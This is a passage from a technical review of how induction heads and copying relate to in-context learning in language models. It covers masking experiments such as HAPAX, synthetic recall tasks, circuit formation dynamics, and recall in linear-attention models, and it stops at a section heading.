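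They had first tried to suppress the induction heads directly. When they penalised the attention pattern of these heads, the model learned to copy by attending to a neighbouring position instead. When they reset the weights of every head whose prefix-matching score rose above 0.3, a model with 160 million parameters formed about three times as many induction heads as usual. The models kept learning to copy as long as copying reduced the loss, so they changed the training so that copying no longer reduced it.

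The HAPAX model copied less than the ordinary model. At the end of training, its accuracy at continuing a repeated random sequence was 66 per cent lower. In the ordinary model, 12 of the 128 attention heads reached a prefix-matching score above 0.8 at some point, most of them in a sudden early rise. Only one head did so in the HAPAX model, where prefix matching developed gradually.

A model that learns from fewer tokens might copy less for that reason alone. As a control, Şahin and colleagues trained a third model with the same number of masked positions in each context, but chosen at random. After 5,000 steps, this model continued random sequences with 93.5 per cent accuracy, compared with 93.7 per cent for the ordinary model and 13.3 per cent for the HAPAX model. The choice of positions therefore explains the loss of copying. The control run stopped at that point, so it can't show how random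 masking would have affected few-shot accuracy at the end of training.

### Abstractive tasks survive, extractive tasks suffer

The main test used 34 abstractive tasks with five examples in each prompt. Some tasks have so few possible answers that the right one often appears among the examples. The task that asks what instrument a musician plays, for example, has only four possible answers. Şahin and colleagues therefore tested each model twice, once with ordinary prompts and once with examples chosen so that none had the same answer as the question being tested.

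| Type of task (number of tasks) | Ordinary prompts: ordinary model (%) | Ordinary prompts: HAPAX (%) | Answer kept out: ordinary model (%) | Answer kept out: HAPAX (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules about letters (8) | 28.6 | 27.3 | 25.7 | 31.7 |
| Word forms and meanings (4) | 30.3 | 39.8 | 30.3 | 39.9 |
| Knowledge (11) | 18.1 | 18.8 | 12.4 | 21.4 |
| Translation (8) | 4.3 | 6.1 | 4.3 | 6.1 |
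| Whole passages (3) | 39.2 | 9.4 | 4.7 | 18.1 |
| All (34) | 20.6 | 19.5 | 15.1 | 22.1 |

With ordinary prompts, the two models did about equally well overall. When the examples did not contain the answer, the HAPAX model was 7 points ahead. It did better on 26 of the 28 tasks where the difference was statistically significant.

The two models also began to learn these tasks at about the same time. In two further pairs of training runs, when the examples did not contain the answer, both kinds of model scored below 3 per cent until step 3,000 and then improved together. The HAPAX model also developed function-vector heads and concept heads, and its function-vector heads mattered more for abstractive tasks than its heads with high prefix-matching scores. This is evidence against the idea that function-vector heads can develop only after a burst of strong induction heads.

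The HAPAX model did much worse than the ordinary model on extractive tasks, with an average accuracy of about 30 per cent over 28 tasks, compared with 51 per cent. It did worse on 23 of the 24 tasks where the difference was significant. When asked to pick the first of five words, for example, it was right 17.1 per cent of the time, compared with 95.6 per cent for the ordinary model. Choosing one of the five words at random would be right 20 per cent of the time.

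Two models with 2.8 billion parameters, trained on 52.4 billion tokens, gave similar results. The HAPAX model averaged 25.2 per cent on abstractive tasks, compared with 23.0 per cent for the ordinary model. When the answer did not appear in the examples, the averages were 30.3 and 18.4 per cent. The HAPAX model did worse on all 28 extractive tasks.

#### A stricter mask

The first mask covered only exact repetitions, but a model might still learn to copy from near-repetitions. For example, many models treat "National" with and without a space before it as different tokens. Şahin and colleagues therefore trained another 1-billion-parameter model with a mask that also covered pairs of similar tokens. They measured similarity by the angle between the lists of numbers that represent the tokens at the model's input. The score is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and about 0 when they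 are unrelated. The two versions of "National" score 0.84, and the mask treated any two tokens scoring above 0.3 as the same.

Masking 52.5 per cent of the training tokens reduced accuracy on random sequences by 89 per cent relative to the ordinary model. Accuracy on abstractive tasks fell to 10.9 per cent with ordinary prompts and 12.8 per cent when the answer was kept out of the prompt. However, translation accuracy rose to 7.9 per cent, and accuracy at naming capitals was 29.1 per cent, about the same as the ordinary model's 29.6 per cent.

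At least two things could explain the overall drop. The model may have needed some of the copying that the stricter mask removed, or it may have learned less because more than half of the tokens no longer counted. A control with 52.5 per cent random masking would help to distinguish them, but Şahin and colleagues did not train one. The result for capitals does show that a model can learn some abstractive tasks even when it can barely copy.

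### How much follows from HAPAX

The experiment reduced copying but didn't eliminate it. The trained model kept about a third of the ordinary model's accuracy on random sequences, and one of its heads still had a high prefix-matching score. A few weak induction heads may be enough to help other mechanisms develop. The mask also doesn't affect most approximate matching, so a head that looks up earlier examples by similarity of meaning can still reduce the loss.

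The mask removes the reward for copying, and it also rewards the model for avoiding tokens that an induction head would copy. In "vex lum pod kri vex lum kri", an induction head at the second "lum" would predict "pod", since "pod" followed "lum" before. The next token is "kri", so the prediction is wrong, and this position counts towards the loss. Copying what followed an earlier occurrence would give the wrong answer at every position that counts, because the rule masks the positions where it would give the right one.

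To avoid these tokens, a model must first find them, which requires much the same lookup as copying. There is some evidence that the HAPAX model does this. Of its ten heads with the highest prefix-matching scores, six made the token they should have copied less likely, compared with two of ten in the ordinary model. Part of the recall circuit may therefore have survived with its effect reversed. This weakens the claim that in-context learning can develop without recall circuits, but not the finding that it can develop with much less copying.

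#### Why neither version of the test is neutral

A model's tendency to repeat or avoid answers from the examples affects its score on both versions of the few-shot test. Repeating them helps when the right answer is among the examples, and avoiding them helps when it is not.

Sentiment classification shows how large this effect can be. With ordinary prompts, the ordinary model scored 64.6 per cent and the HAPAX model 17.4 per cent. When the correct answer was kept out of the examples, the ordinary model fell to 2.7 per cent and the HAPAX model rose to 36.8 per cent. The task has only two labels, so if the right answer is "positive", all five examples must be labelled "negative". "Negative" is then a reasonable answer given the prompt, but it is scored as wrong.

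The fairest comparisons come from tasks whose answers rarely repeat, because keeping the right answer out of the prompt then changes almost nothing. Word-form and translation tasks meet this condition, and the HAPAX model did better than the ordinary model on both. It gave the right past tense in 78.2 per cent of cases, against 55.3 per cent for the ordinary model, and the right plural in 76.6 per cent, against 63.9 per cent.

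The model trained with HAPAX may have become better at abstractive tasks because more of its training went into predictions that can't be made by copying. HAPAX averages the loss over the unmasked tokens only, so each of them counts for nearly one and a half times as much as in ordinary training. The gains therefore don't necessarily mean that copying gets in the way of other learning.

#### Low accuracy and few training runs

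Many of the scores are too low to be informative. The ordinary model gave the right antonym in 0.7 per cent of cases and the HAPAX model in 2.2 per cent. Both averaged under 7 per cent on translation. An experiment can hardly show that an ability survives without copying if the ordinary model rarely succeeds at the task. The results for past tenses, plurals and capitals are therefore more convincing than the average over all 34 tasks.

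The comparison also doesn't include a test without examples, so it doesn't separate learning from prior knowledge. But Şahin and colleagues found that both models did better on most tasks with five examples than with one, which suggests that the models were using the prompt.

The main figures come from one ordinary run and one HAPAX run. The two further pairs, with different starting weights, hardware and numerical precision, showed the same changes in prefix matching and the same timing of abstractive learning. Together with the 2.8-billion-parameter pair, they make it unlikely that the overall pattern arose by chance. A difference of a point or two between the averages could still easily be chance.

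The strongest conclusion is that abstractive few-shot learning doesn't need the strong copying, or the sudden appearance of induction heads, that ordinary training produces. In a further ablation, removing just two previous-token heads brought the ordinary model's accuracy close to zero, while the HAPAX model was less sensitive to losing such heads. Testing only the finished ordinary model could therefore easily lead to the opposite conclusion, because that model had come to depend on a part of the circuit that the HAPAX model could partly do without.

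### What the token-loss difference measures

The HAPAX models show almost no in-context learning by the usual token-loss difference. In the two further pairs of runs, the ordinary models' score reached 0.45 nats at step 1,600 and then settled at about 0.42. The HAPAX models' score stayed near zero until step 1,800 and then became negative, so they predicted the 500th token worse than the 50th. This is probably because later tokens more often complete a pair that has already occurred, and HAPAX trains a model not to predict such tokens.

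Şahin and colleagues then recalculated the score using only texts in which copying could predict neither the 50th token nor the 500th. On these texts, the ordinary model's score no longer rose suddenly, and there was no statistically clear difference between the two models' scores. The HAPAX model had a lower loss than the ordinary model at both positions.

The sudden rise that Olsson and colleagues observed therefore mainly reflects models learning to copy, as Yin and Steinhardt's ablations had suggested. HAPAX also shows that a model can learn to do abstractive tasks while this measure gets worse. The measure still captures a real use of context, since nearly a third of the training tokens completed a repeated pair, but a change in it is weak evidence about few-shot learning in general.

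### Changing the examples that build induction heads

This affects how to interpret *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, which describes the opposite outcome as causal evidence that induction heads support in-context learning. The researchers estimated how much each training sample contributed to the strength of a chosen head. They then retrained Pythia models of 14 to 160 million parameters, either removing the most influential samples or repeating them. They changed at most 10 per cent of the samples in the period when induction heads normally form.

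Leaving these samples out delayed or weakened induction heads, and repeating them made the heads form sooner. Random changes to the same number of samples had little effect. In both experiments, in-context learning changed in the same direction as the heads.

However, the study measures in-context learning only by a version of the token-loss difference, comparing the loss at the 500th token of Wikipedia text with the average loss over the first 50 tokens. If this score mostly reflects copying, the experiment shows only that a model can be trained to copy sooner. That is a useful check on the role of induction heads, but it provides no direct evidence about abstractive tasks.

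The most influential samples are highly repetitive, and include XML files, tables, mathematical markup and strings of one meaningless sequence repeated many times. This is another complication, because such samples could improve a model's use of repetition through several components at once, not only through the heads that the researchers tracked. The paper acknowledges that hidden common causes remain possible.

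The effect on the heads was also temporary. Models trained with and without the influential samples eventually reached similar induction scores, so the samples mainly changed how soon the heads formed. In a separate experiment, the researchers had a language model write programs that generated text with the same repetitive patterns. Adding this text raised induction scores by 10 to 16 per cent by the end of the period and had little effect on the models' general loss or factual knowledge.

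#### Turning the circuit up and down

Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, controlled the circuit more precisely in a model with 3 million parameters and two attention layers. They started from the susceptibility of each head, which measures how the head's contribution to the loss responds to a small change in the training data. If χ is a table of these responses, then

change in the model's structure = χ × change in the data

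The researchers chose a change in structure and solved the equation for the change in the data that would produce it. The calculation picked out the tokens that most strongly engage the induction circuit, mostly continuations of repeated pairs. The researchers then multiplied the loss on these tokens by 0, 1, 2 or 4 and trained four models with each multiplier.

With a weight of 0, induction heads hardly formed. With a weight of 2 or 4, they formed earlier and reached higher prefix-matching scores. Models with normal weights usually had one induction head and sometimes two, while those with a weight of 4 often had three. Previous-token heads changed in a similar way.

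The zero setting closely resembles HAPAX, although the two groups chose their tokens by different methods. Their agreement makes it more credible that repeated pairs drive the circuit to form. Suppressing these tokens also altered how the models handled numbers and parts of words, so the change was not perfectly targeted. Wang and Murfet studied the circuit rather than few-shot learning, and left its connection to the model's wider behaviour to future work.

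### More copying does not guarantee better few-shot learning

In *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, Sabry and Belz (2025) tested whether additional training on copying improves few-shot accuracy. They trained models with 130 million, 500 million and 1 billion parameters on ordinary text mixed with short artificial snippets. In some runs, each snippet contained 20 random tokens followed by the same 20 tokens in the same order. In other runs, the second half repeated the tokens in reverse order, or the direction varied at random between snippets.

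At the start of training, about half of the natural texts had a snippet before them. This share fell steadily to zero by the end, so the model practised copying mostly when induction heads normally form. Models of the same size trained for the same number of steps.

The snippets made induction heads more active but did not consistently improve few-shot accuracy. On 14 standard benchmarks, the best score with snippets at 500 million parameters was 23.9 per cent, against 23.6 per cent with natural text alone. At 1 billion parameters, the scores were 24.3 and 24.2 per cent. On 19 simpler tasks from the collection that Todd and colleagues used for function vectors, the billion-parameter model trained only on natural text did best.

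Sabry and Belz then removed the 2 per cent of heads with the highest induction scores in each layer. This hurt few-shot learning more than removing random heads did, and the relative drop was largest in models trained only on natural text. The extra training on copying seems to have spread copying over more heads without making the model's few-shot answers depend on it more. The result also shows that a head's induction score is a poor measure of how much it contributes.

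The lack of improvement could have more mundane explanations. The snippets took the place of some natural text in training, and that loss may have offset any benefit. Repeating random tokens is also a very narrow exercise, so the experiment doesn't show that richer kinds of repetition would be equally unhelpful.

#### Models that reuse their layers

*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* reports a more favourable result for induction heads. It compares three models trained on the same 100 billion tokens in the same order. The first is an ordinary 36-layer model with 3 billion parameters, the second grew from 4 layers to 36 by copying its own layers, and the third is a looped model that has 28 layers and runs eight of them twice.

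The grown and looped models gained more from context than the ordinary model, as measured by the fall in loss between early and later tokens. This was partly because they were worse at predicting early tokens. The looped model's loss was still higher than the ordinary model's at the end of the text. The grown model caught up after about 1,000 tokens and did better from then on, so its larger gain can't be due only to a worse start.

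On school mathematics problems, the grown model's lead over the ordinary model widened with more examples, reaching about 7 points with eight. The looped model also did better than the ordinary one, but its lead had almost disappeared at eight examples. It therefore gained less from the additional examples than the ordinary model did, even though it gained more from context as measured by token loss.

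In ablations that spared the strongest function-vector heads, removing larger numbers of induction heads hurt few-shot performance more in the grown and looped models than in the ordinary model. It also reduced the token-loss difference more in those two models. Function-vector heads still mattered more than induction heads for few-shot performance in all three models.

These results suggest that the way a model acquires its depth affects how much it relies on induction. Growing and looping change much more than the induction heads, so the results do not show that stronger induction caused the better few-shot results. The looped model relied more on its strongest heads than the ordinary model did, although by the end of training both models' heads scored about the same on prefix matching, the standard test. Each kind of model had only one training run.

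### How far the type of task explains the differences

Separating extractive from abstractive tasks resolves much of the apparent conflict. HAPAX models fall furthest behind ordinary models on extractive tasks, where copying can supply the answer, and do about as well on abstractive ones. The results of *Mechanistic Data Attribution* fit this pattern, because copying improves scores on its measure of in-context learning.

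The few-shot results for grown and looped models could also fit it, but this is harder to tell. The ablations used 19 tasks, including extractive ones, such as choosing the first of five items, and others, such as translating words. The researchers compared the models on the average over these tasks, so the greater reliance on induction heads could come mostly from the extractive ones. Separate results for the two types of task would settle this.

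The division is less clear for classification. Şahin and colleagues count sentiment classification as abstractive, but its labels normally appear in the prompt, and the HAPAX model did far worse on it with ordinary prompts. Similarly, Crosbie and Shutova found that removing induction heads hurts classification.

The type of task does not explain why additional copying practice failed to help. In several of Sabry and Belz's simpler tasks, the model chooses a word from the prompt, so stronger copying should have helped somewhat. Perhaps natural text already contains enough repetition. In the text used for HAPAX, copying could predict almost a third of the tokens, so a few more exact copies may add little.

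Abstractive learning may depend on a looser kind of repetition. *Parallel Structures in Pre-training Data Yield In-Context Learning* (2024) studies parallel structures, pairs of phrases in the same text that follow a similar template. For example, a text might mention "the capital of France, Paris" and later "the capital of Japan, Tokyo". Removing these structures from the training data reduced in-context accuracy by 51.1 per cent on average, compared with 1.5 per cent for removing random tokens. Parallel structures also had a larger effect than exact repetitions of word sequences.

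The HAPAX mask would remove some of the exact repetition in this example, such as the second "capital of", but "Tokyo" would still count towards the loss, so the model could still learn to use the earlier phrase to predict the later one. This could explain why abstractive abilities held up under the exact mask but declined under the stricter one, though Şahin and colleagues did not test that explanation. For the same reason, HAPAX provides much more evidence about literal copying than about approximate matching, which may be what connects recall to abstractive learning.

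## Small models trained on artificial tasks

Şahin and colleagues had to mask almost a third of a model's training text to weaken copying, and the model still learned to copy to some extent. In an artificial task, researchers write the training data themselves, so they can decide whether copying, memorising or some other strategy reduces the loss. The models are also small enough to train many times, and sometimes simple enough to explain weight by weight.

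Researchers often design artificial tasks so that the answer appears in the context next to an item that matches the query. A transformer that solves such a task from the context needs something like an induction head, whether or not language models need one for few-shot learning. These experiments are therefore good evidence about how a recall circuit forms and what can displace it, but weak evidence about how much of a language model's in-context learning depends on it.

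### Memorising labels or looking them up

*Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Chan, Santoro and colleagues, 2022) introduced a task that many later studies adapt. The task uses Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters, each drawn by 20 people. The model sees eight images, each followed by a numeric label, and must predict the label of a ninth image. Every character keeps the same label throughout training, so the model can either memorise the labels in its weights (in-weights learning) or find the same character in the context and copy its label.

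Two tests distinguish these strategies. One uses new characters labelled 0 or 1 at random, so only the context helps, and guessing is right 50 per cent of the time. The other uses familiar characters but leaves the query's character out of the context, so the model must rely on memory.

Training sequences were "bursty" if the query's character appeared three times in the context. This imitates ordinary text, where a name may occur many times in one article and then not again for a long while. A second character also appeared three times, so the model couldn't succeed by giving the most common label.

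A larger share of bursty sequences made the model better at using the context and worse at memorising. Raising the number of characters from 100 to 1,600 had the same effect, probably because the model saw each character less often. More varied drawings of each character also favoured using the context over memorising. This surprised the researchers, since variation makes both harder, but it hampered memorising more.

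In most of these experiments, the model learned one strategy at the expense of the other. It learned both when some characters were much more common than others, with frequencies that followed Zipf's law:

frequency of a character ∝ 1 / rank^α

With 12,800 characters (the originals plus rotated and flipped versions) and α = 1, the most common character makes up about 10 per cent of draws and the 1,000th about 0.01 per cent. The model memorised the most common characters and still used the context for new ones. Word frequencies in natural languages also have an α of about 1, though Chan and colleagues caution that the best value may depend on the training set-up.

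In *Unlocking In-Context Learning for Natural Datasets Beyond Language Modelling*, Bratulić, Mittal and colleagues (2025) trained models on three harder image collections and found that bursty sequences alone produced no in-context learning. It appeared only when the context contained exact copies of the query image. On Omniglot, one exact copy per sequence was enough. They argue that a previous-token head, which stores the information to be retrieved, is useful only if the model can also match the query to earlier items, and vice versa. Exact copies make matching trivial, which lets the previous-token head develop. Text contains many exact copies, so language models may get this help automatically.

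### What causes the abrupt jump

*The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning* (Reddy, 2024) simplified the task further by replacing the images with random points. Each context contained eight labelled points, with 32 possible labels. The network had two attention layers with one head each, followed by a small classifier. Burstiness, the number of classes and Zipf's law affected this network much as they had the larger model.

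In-context accuracy first rose slowly, then jumped to 100 per cent. During the slow phase, the network learned to pick one of the eight labels in the context at random, which raised its chance of a right answer from 1 in 32 to 1 in 8. At the jump, each label began attending to the item before it, and at the same time the query began attending to the right label.

Reddy went beyond this coincidence in time by replacing the attention layers with a formula that has only two adjustable numbers. One sets how strongly each token attends to the token before it, and the other sets how strongly the query matches what those tokens have stored. The formula can express an induction head and little else. With the same classifier on top, this version showed the same abrupt jump and all the same effects of the training data. This is strong evidence that an induction head is enough to explain the jump in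 this task, although Reddy notes that larger models may use other mechanisms.

An even simpler version shows why the change is abrupt. Let p be the strength of attention to the previous token, m the strength of matching, c the strength with which the classifier turns a retrieved label into an answer, and N the number of examples. Then

y = m × e^p / (e^p + N)

z = c × (e^y − 1) / (e^y + 2N)

where z is the lead that the right label has over the other labels in the context. With eight examples, setting m to 6 while p is 0 gives a lead of only 0.05c. Setting p to 6 while m is 0 gives no lead at all. Setting both to 6 gives 0.95c. Neither half of the circuit is worth much alone, so the loss hardly falls until both have begun to form.

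The slow phase starts this process. Even when y is 0, the correct label has a lead of c/17 over labels absent from the context, so the classifier can begin to learn. If every context contains all possible labels, this first step disappears. When Reddy tested this with eight labels, only two of six runs reached the in-context solution, and the other four ended in a worse one.

### Supplying parts of the circuit during training

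Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, studied the same jump by intervening during training. Each sequence had two labelled images and a query, and the labels changed from one sequence to the next, so memorising them could not help. A two-layer model guessed between the two labels for a while, then its accuracy jumped from 50 to 99.99 per cent.

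The researchers then "clamped" parts of the computation, fixing them at their ideal values from the start, and let the model learn the rest. If the loss still falls abruptly, the remaining parts probably depend on each other.

| Supplied from the start | Fall in loss |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Abrupt, over about 200,000 updates |
| Attention to the previous token | Abrupt, much as before |
| The whole previous-token head | Abrupt, over about 75,000 updates |
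| Previous-token head and matching | Smooth |
| Previous-token head and copying | Nearly smooth |

Singh and colleagues conclude that three components have to develop together: the previous-token head, matching the query, and copying the label to the output. Increasing the number of labels delayed the jump by making copying harder to learn, although earlier researchers had usually assumed that copying was easy. Increasing the number of characters also delayed the jump, because it made matching harder.

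A simple product shows how such components slow each other's learning. Suppose a model is trained to make a × b × c equal 1, and its loss is half the squared error. If all three numbers start at 0.1, the gradient on a has a magnitude of about 0.01. If b and c are already 1 while a is still 0.1, the magnitude is 0.9, or about 90 times as large.

The experiment also supports Wang's finding that copying is redundant. All eight heads in the second layer became induction heads to some degree. The model scored about 98 per cent both without its strongest head and with only that head left in the second layer. An ordinary ablation would therefore have made this head look almost irrelevant, even though it can nearly solve the task alone.

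### Reducing the circuit to three numbers

In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) study a similar task and prove that, in a simplified two-layer transformer, training can change the weights in only 19 independent ways, however large the model is. In their experiments, only three of these changes grew large. One makes each label attend to the item before it, another matches the query to the stored items, and the third outputs the retrieved label. When they froze the other 16, the induction head formed slightly sooner.

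In an induction head, the output always develops first, then the matching, and last the attention to the previous token. An untrained attention layer returns an average of everything in the context, which contains a faint trace of the right label. The output can learn from this trace, whose strength is proportional to 1/N for N labelled examples. Matching also depends on a second faint trace, so its signal is proportional to 1/N². The total time the induction head takes to form therefore grows with N², so doubling the number of examples makes it take about four times as long.

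The proofs assume that all weights start at zero and that every update uses the whole data distribution. The result on timing also assumes that only the three numbers can change and that the query always repeats the last item in the context. In language models, by contrast, Aoyama and colleagues found that induction heads formed after fewer updates when contexts were longer. The two results are compatible because a longer text gives a language model more predictions to learn from in each update, whereas Muşat and colleagues train on one prediction per sequence.

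Zucchet and colleagues found a similar delay in associative recall, which took longer to emerge when the context held more pairs or the vocabulary was larger. In a simpler regression task, they calculated that repeating the relevant token B times shortens the initial plateau by a factor of about B, which offsets some of the delay from a long context.

### Recall can fade while the loss improves

In-context learning can fade as training continues. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) repeated the Omniglot experiment in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, using only bursty sequences and training for up to 50 million updates instead of 500,000. Accuracy on characters with new, randomly assigned labels rose, then gradually fell, while the training loss kept improving. The model slowly switched from looking up labels in the context to memorizing them, even though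 lookup could have solved every training sequence.

Making the model deeper did not prevent the decline in in-context learning. More characters, wider layers and a moderate Zipf skew slowed or delayed it, and a penalty on large weights seemed to stop it. Because the penalty favours solutions with small weights, Singh and colleagues infer that the in-context solution needs smaller weights than the memorised one. They did not test language models, but suggest that the large vocabulary and skewed word frequencies of language may explain why nobody had reported such a decline in those models.

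Whether a network keeps its ability to learn in context depends on the set-up. In *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning*, a 2024 paper on another version of the Omniglot task, the transformer at first classified rare characters from the context but later lost this ability, while Reddy's smaller network kept it.

#### One head, two strategies

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, found that their two-layer model's later strategy relied on memorised labels, but only if the right label appeared somewhere in the context. Which image was next to that label no longer mattered.

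One experiment tested whether a model used the labels in its context or the ones it had memorised, by swapping characters' labels at test time. For example, two characters labelled 24 and 25 throughout training were labelled 25 and 24 in the test context. Early in training, the model gave the label from the context, but later it gave the memorised one.

The heads in the second layer hardly changed during this switch and still copied a selected label to the output. The heads in the first layer, however, stopped attending to the previous token and began attending to their own position. Putting the second layer from the end of training into copies of the model saved earlier barely changed how those copies behaved. Freezing the first layer kept the model from changing strategy.

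The two strategies also help each other. A model trained only on sequences with random labels, where the answer could only come from the context, went a long time without improving. It learned quickly when given a second layer from a model that had finished ordinary training. In-context learning therefore emerged more easily when the training data also allowed another strategy. But if the later strategy had already formed completely, in-context learning never appeared.

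Singh and colleagues made in-context learning last in both their small model and a 12-layer one by making the relevant image in the context identical to the query. The same change helped Bratulić and colleagues.

These results make it less surprising that Yin and Steinhardt saw induction heads become function-vector heads in language models. A head can keep copying while the circuit around it uses the copied information for a different purpose. The results also limit what a recall score can predict, because a model may pass a recall test at one point in training and fail it later, even though its loss is lower.

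### When the answer is not in the context

Linear regression is the standard artificial task whose answer appears nowhere in the prompt. The model sees inputs with their outputs and has to predict the output for a new input. Garg and colleagues (2022) trained transformers on many such problems, and the models learned to solve new ones from examples alone. Reddy notes that such models have an error comparable to an optimal statistical predictor's.

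Suppose each output is w₁ times the first input number plus w₂ times the second, with both weights hidden. The prompt gives two examples and a query:

(1, 1) → 5

(1, −1) → −1

(2, 1) → ?

Adding the two examples gives 2w₁ = 4, so w₁ is 2 and w₂ is 3. The answer is 2 × 2 + 3 × 1 = 7, which is not in the prompt. A head that divides its attention between the two outputs can return only a number between −1 and 5.

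Von Oswald and colleagues (2022) proposed that transformers solve such problems by a process like gradient descent, carried out as they read the prompt. Starting with both weights at zero, the errors on the two examples are 5 and −1. One step of size 0.5 changes the weights to

0.5 × [5 × (1, 1) + (−1) × (1, −1)] = (2, 3)

These examples are unusually convenient, and most problems would take more steps. The prediction for the query can also be written as

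0.5 × [5 × 3 + (−1) × 1] = 7

where 3 and 1 are the products of the query with the first and second example inputs. This looks much like attention, since it weights each example's output by how well its input matches the query. But the weights are 1.5 and 0.5, which add up to 2, so they are not shares of attention. Regression therefore resembles recall in comparing the query with earlier examples, but it has to combine their outputs instead of copying one.

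Copying is also not enough when the model has to infer from the examples which task to perform. Minegishi and colleagues (2025) studied such a task and found that several circuits formed in successive phases.

### Two mechanisms behind one apparent ability

Daniels, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall*, combined recall and calculation in one task. Their data come from simple dynamical systems, each of which turns one list of five numbers into the next by a fixed rule:

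xᵢ₊₁ = U xᵢ

U is a 5 × 5 matrix that rotates or reflects the list without changing its length as a vector. Each system has its own random U, and six consecutive states are enough to work it out exactly.

Each training sequence switches between systems. A label marks the start of each segment, and when a label returns, its system resumes where it stopped. The pairing of labels and systems changes with every sequence, so the model must learn it from the context. To predict the first state after a returning label, the model has to recall the label's system and apply that system's rule to its last state. To predict the second state, the model could use the label again, or it could infer without the label which earlier system would have produced the first state.

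The researchers trained a 12-layer transformer with 2.4 million parameters and tested it on contexts with up to 19 systems. It learned to start afresh on a new system after about 2 million training examples. It began to recall a system from its label only after about 15 million examples when the context contained one system, and about 25 million when it contained five. Long before that, it was getting better at predicting the second and later states of a resumed system.

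This order is odd if both predictions use the same mechanism, because the label contains all the information needed for either. Daniels and colleagues tested the alternatives by making the labels misleading.

Replacing the returning label with that of another system in the context made the model's first prediction wrong, as expected if it was using the label. Its later predictions were almost unaffected. With two systems in the context, the error on the second state was about 0.02 after 20 million examples, whether the label was right or wrong.

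They then made all the systems reach the same state at the point of return. The first state no longer distinguished the systems, but the label still identified the right one. The model's error in predicting the second state rose from about 0.01 to nearly 1, roughly the error from always predicting zero. The model had evidently not learned to use the label for that prediction.

The separation is not complete, because the labels came to influence later predictions, though not in a way that helped with recall. Early in training, when a resumed system followed a label that had not appeared before, the model continued the system correctly despite the label. After about 30 million examples, shortly after label-based recall had emerged, it began to predict partly as if the segment came from a new system.

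The researchers also searched for the smallest set of internal connections that could make each prediction.

| Connections kept | Error on first state | Error on second state |
|---|---|---|
| All 32,936 | 0.002 | 0.004 |
| 200, chosen for the first state | 0.01 | 0.64 |
| 40, chosen for the second state | 0.32 | 0.02 |

The two small sets shared no connections. This agrees with the label tests but is weaker evidence, because it comes from an earlier training run and a single arrangement of systems.

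To see whether language models show a similar gap, Daniels and colleagues gave training checkpoints of OLMo-2 7B two examples of English-to-Spanish translation, with the meaningless labels "X:" and "Y:". Accuracy on the first token of the translation jumped after about 50,000 training steps. Accuracy on the second token was higher and improved more gradually. The gap disappeared when the labels named the languages, so it did not arise simply because the second token was easier. Earlier checkpoints could start a translation but could not learn from two examples what the arbitrary labels meant.

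Recall from a label is very close to literal associative recall, and in this experiment it developed after other kinds of in-context learning. At 10 million examples, the model would have failed a recall test even though it could already learn a new system's rule from the context and continue an interrupted system. Recognising which earlier system fits the latest state is also recall, but only in a sense so broad that it makes the claim that recall predicts in-context learning trivial.

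### Where recall is sufficient

Recall alone can solve a task if the context contains the answer next to something that matches the query. The in-context versions of the labelled-example tasks meet this condition, so in-context accuracy on them is practically a measure of recall, and we should expect an induction head to explain it. The closest equivalents in language models are extractive tasks and classification with arbitrary labels, where Crosbie and Shutova found that removing induction heads had large effects.

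In regression, the context contains matching examples but not the answer, and in the dynamical systems tasks, the model must do a calculation after it finds the right system. Most abstractive tasks also require more than recall, although the missing part is usually knowledge stored in the weights rather than arithmetic. Recall may provide part of what these tasks require, but a high recall score does not guarantee that the model can use what it recalls.

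## The recall gap between attention and attention-free models

A transformer's lookup needs more memory and computation as the text grows, because the model stores keys and values for the text and has to search all of them to predict each new token. Attention-free models avoid this by compressing the text into a memory of fixed size or by using fixed filters. Many of them predict text almost as well as transformers overall but recall earlier information less reliably, so comparing the two kinds of model can show how much recall contributes to predicting text.

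### Fixed filters and fixed memories

Some attention-free models use convolutions, which combine earlier tokens with weights that depend only on distance:

output at position i = Σⱼ hⱼ × uᵢ₋ⱼ

Here uᵢ₋ⱼ is the layer's input from j tokens back, and hⱼ is the weight for that distance. After training, the weights are the same for every text, which makes recall harder because the distance to the right token varies. In the "Hakuna Matata" example, Arora and colleagues point out that the model has to look back 10 tokens for one pair and 9 for another. A model can use many filters, each suited to a different distance, but it then needs more of them for longer texts. H3, Hyena and the early versions of RWKV add gates, which multiply the result by another signal computed from the text. Arora and colleagues treat all three as gated convolutions.

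Linear attention instead keeps a grid of numbers, called the state, and adds each new pair to it:

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + kₜvₜᵀ

The term kₜvₜᵀ is the grid obtained by multiplying every entry of the key by every entry of the value. To look something up, the model multiplies the state by the current query:

oₜ = Sₜᵀqₜ = Σᵢ (qₜ · kᵢ) vᵢ

This is ordinary attention without the softmax. The state never grows, and the model no longer needs the separate keys and values because the state already contains their sum.

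The drawback is that pairs with similar keys interfere with each other. Suppose that keys have two entries and values are single numbers. The model stores the value 5 under the key (1, 0) and the value −3 under the key (0.6, 0.8). Its state is then

5 × (1, 0) − 3 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.2, −2.4)

A query for (1, 0) returns 3.2 instead of 5, and a query for (0.6, 0.8) returns 0 instead of −3. The dot product of the two keys is 0.6, so each query also adds 0.6 times the other pair's value. Perpendicular keys, such as (1, 0) and (0, 1), would not interfere, but only two fit into two dimensions and only 64 into 64 dimensions. Softmax attention largely avoids the problem because it stores the pairs separately and its exponential gives extra weight to the best match.

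Newer designs manage the state more carefully. A forget gate shrinks the old state before adding a new pair. The delta rule first checks what the state already returns for the new key, then corrects the difference:

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + βₜkₜ(vₜ − Sₜ₋₁ᵀkₜ)ᵀ

With βₜ set to 1, storing the second pair in the example changes the state to (1.4, −4.8). The correction makes the newer key return exactly −3, but the older key now returns 1.4 instead of 5. State space models such as Mamba use a similar update, with a rate of forgetting that depends on the current token.

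### Which tokens account for the gap

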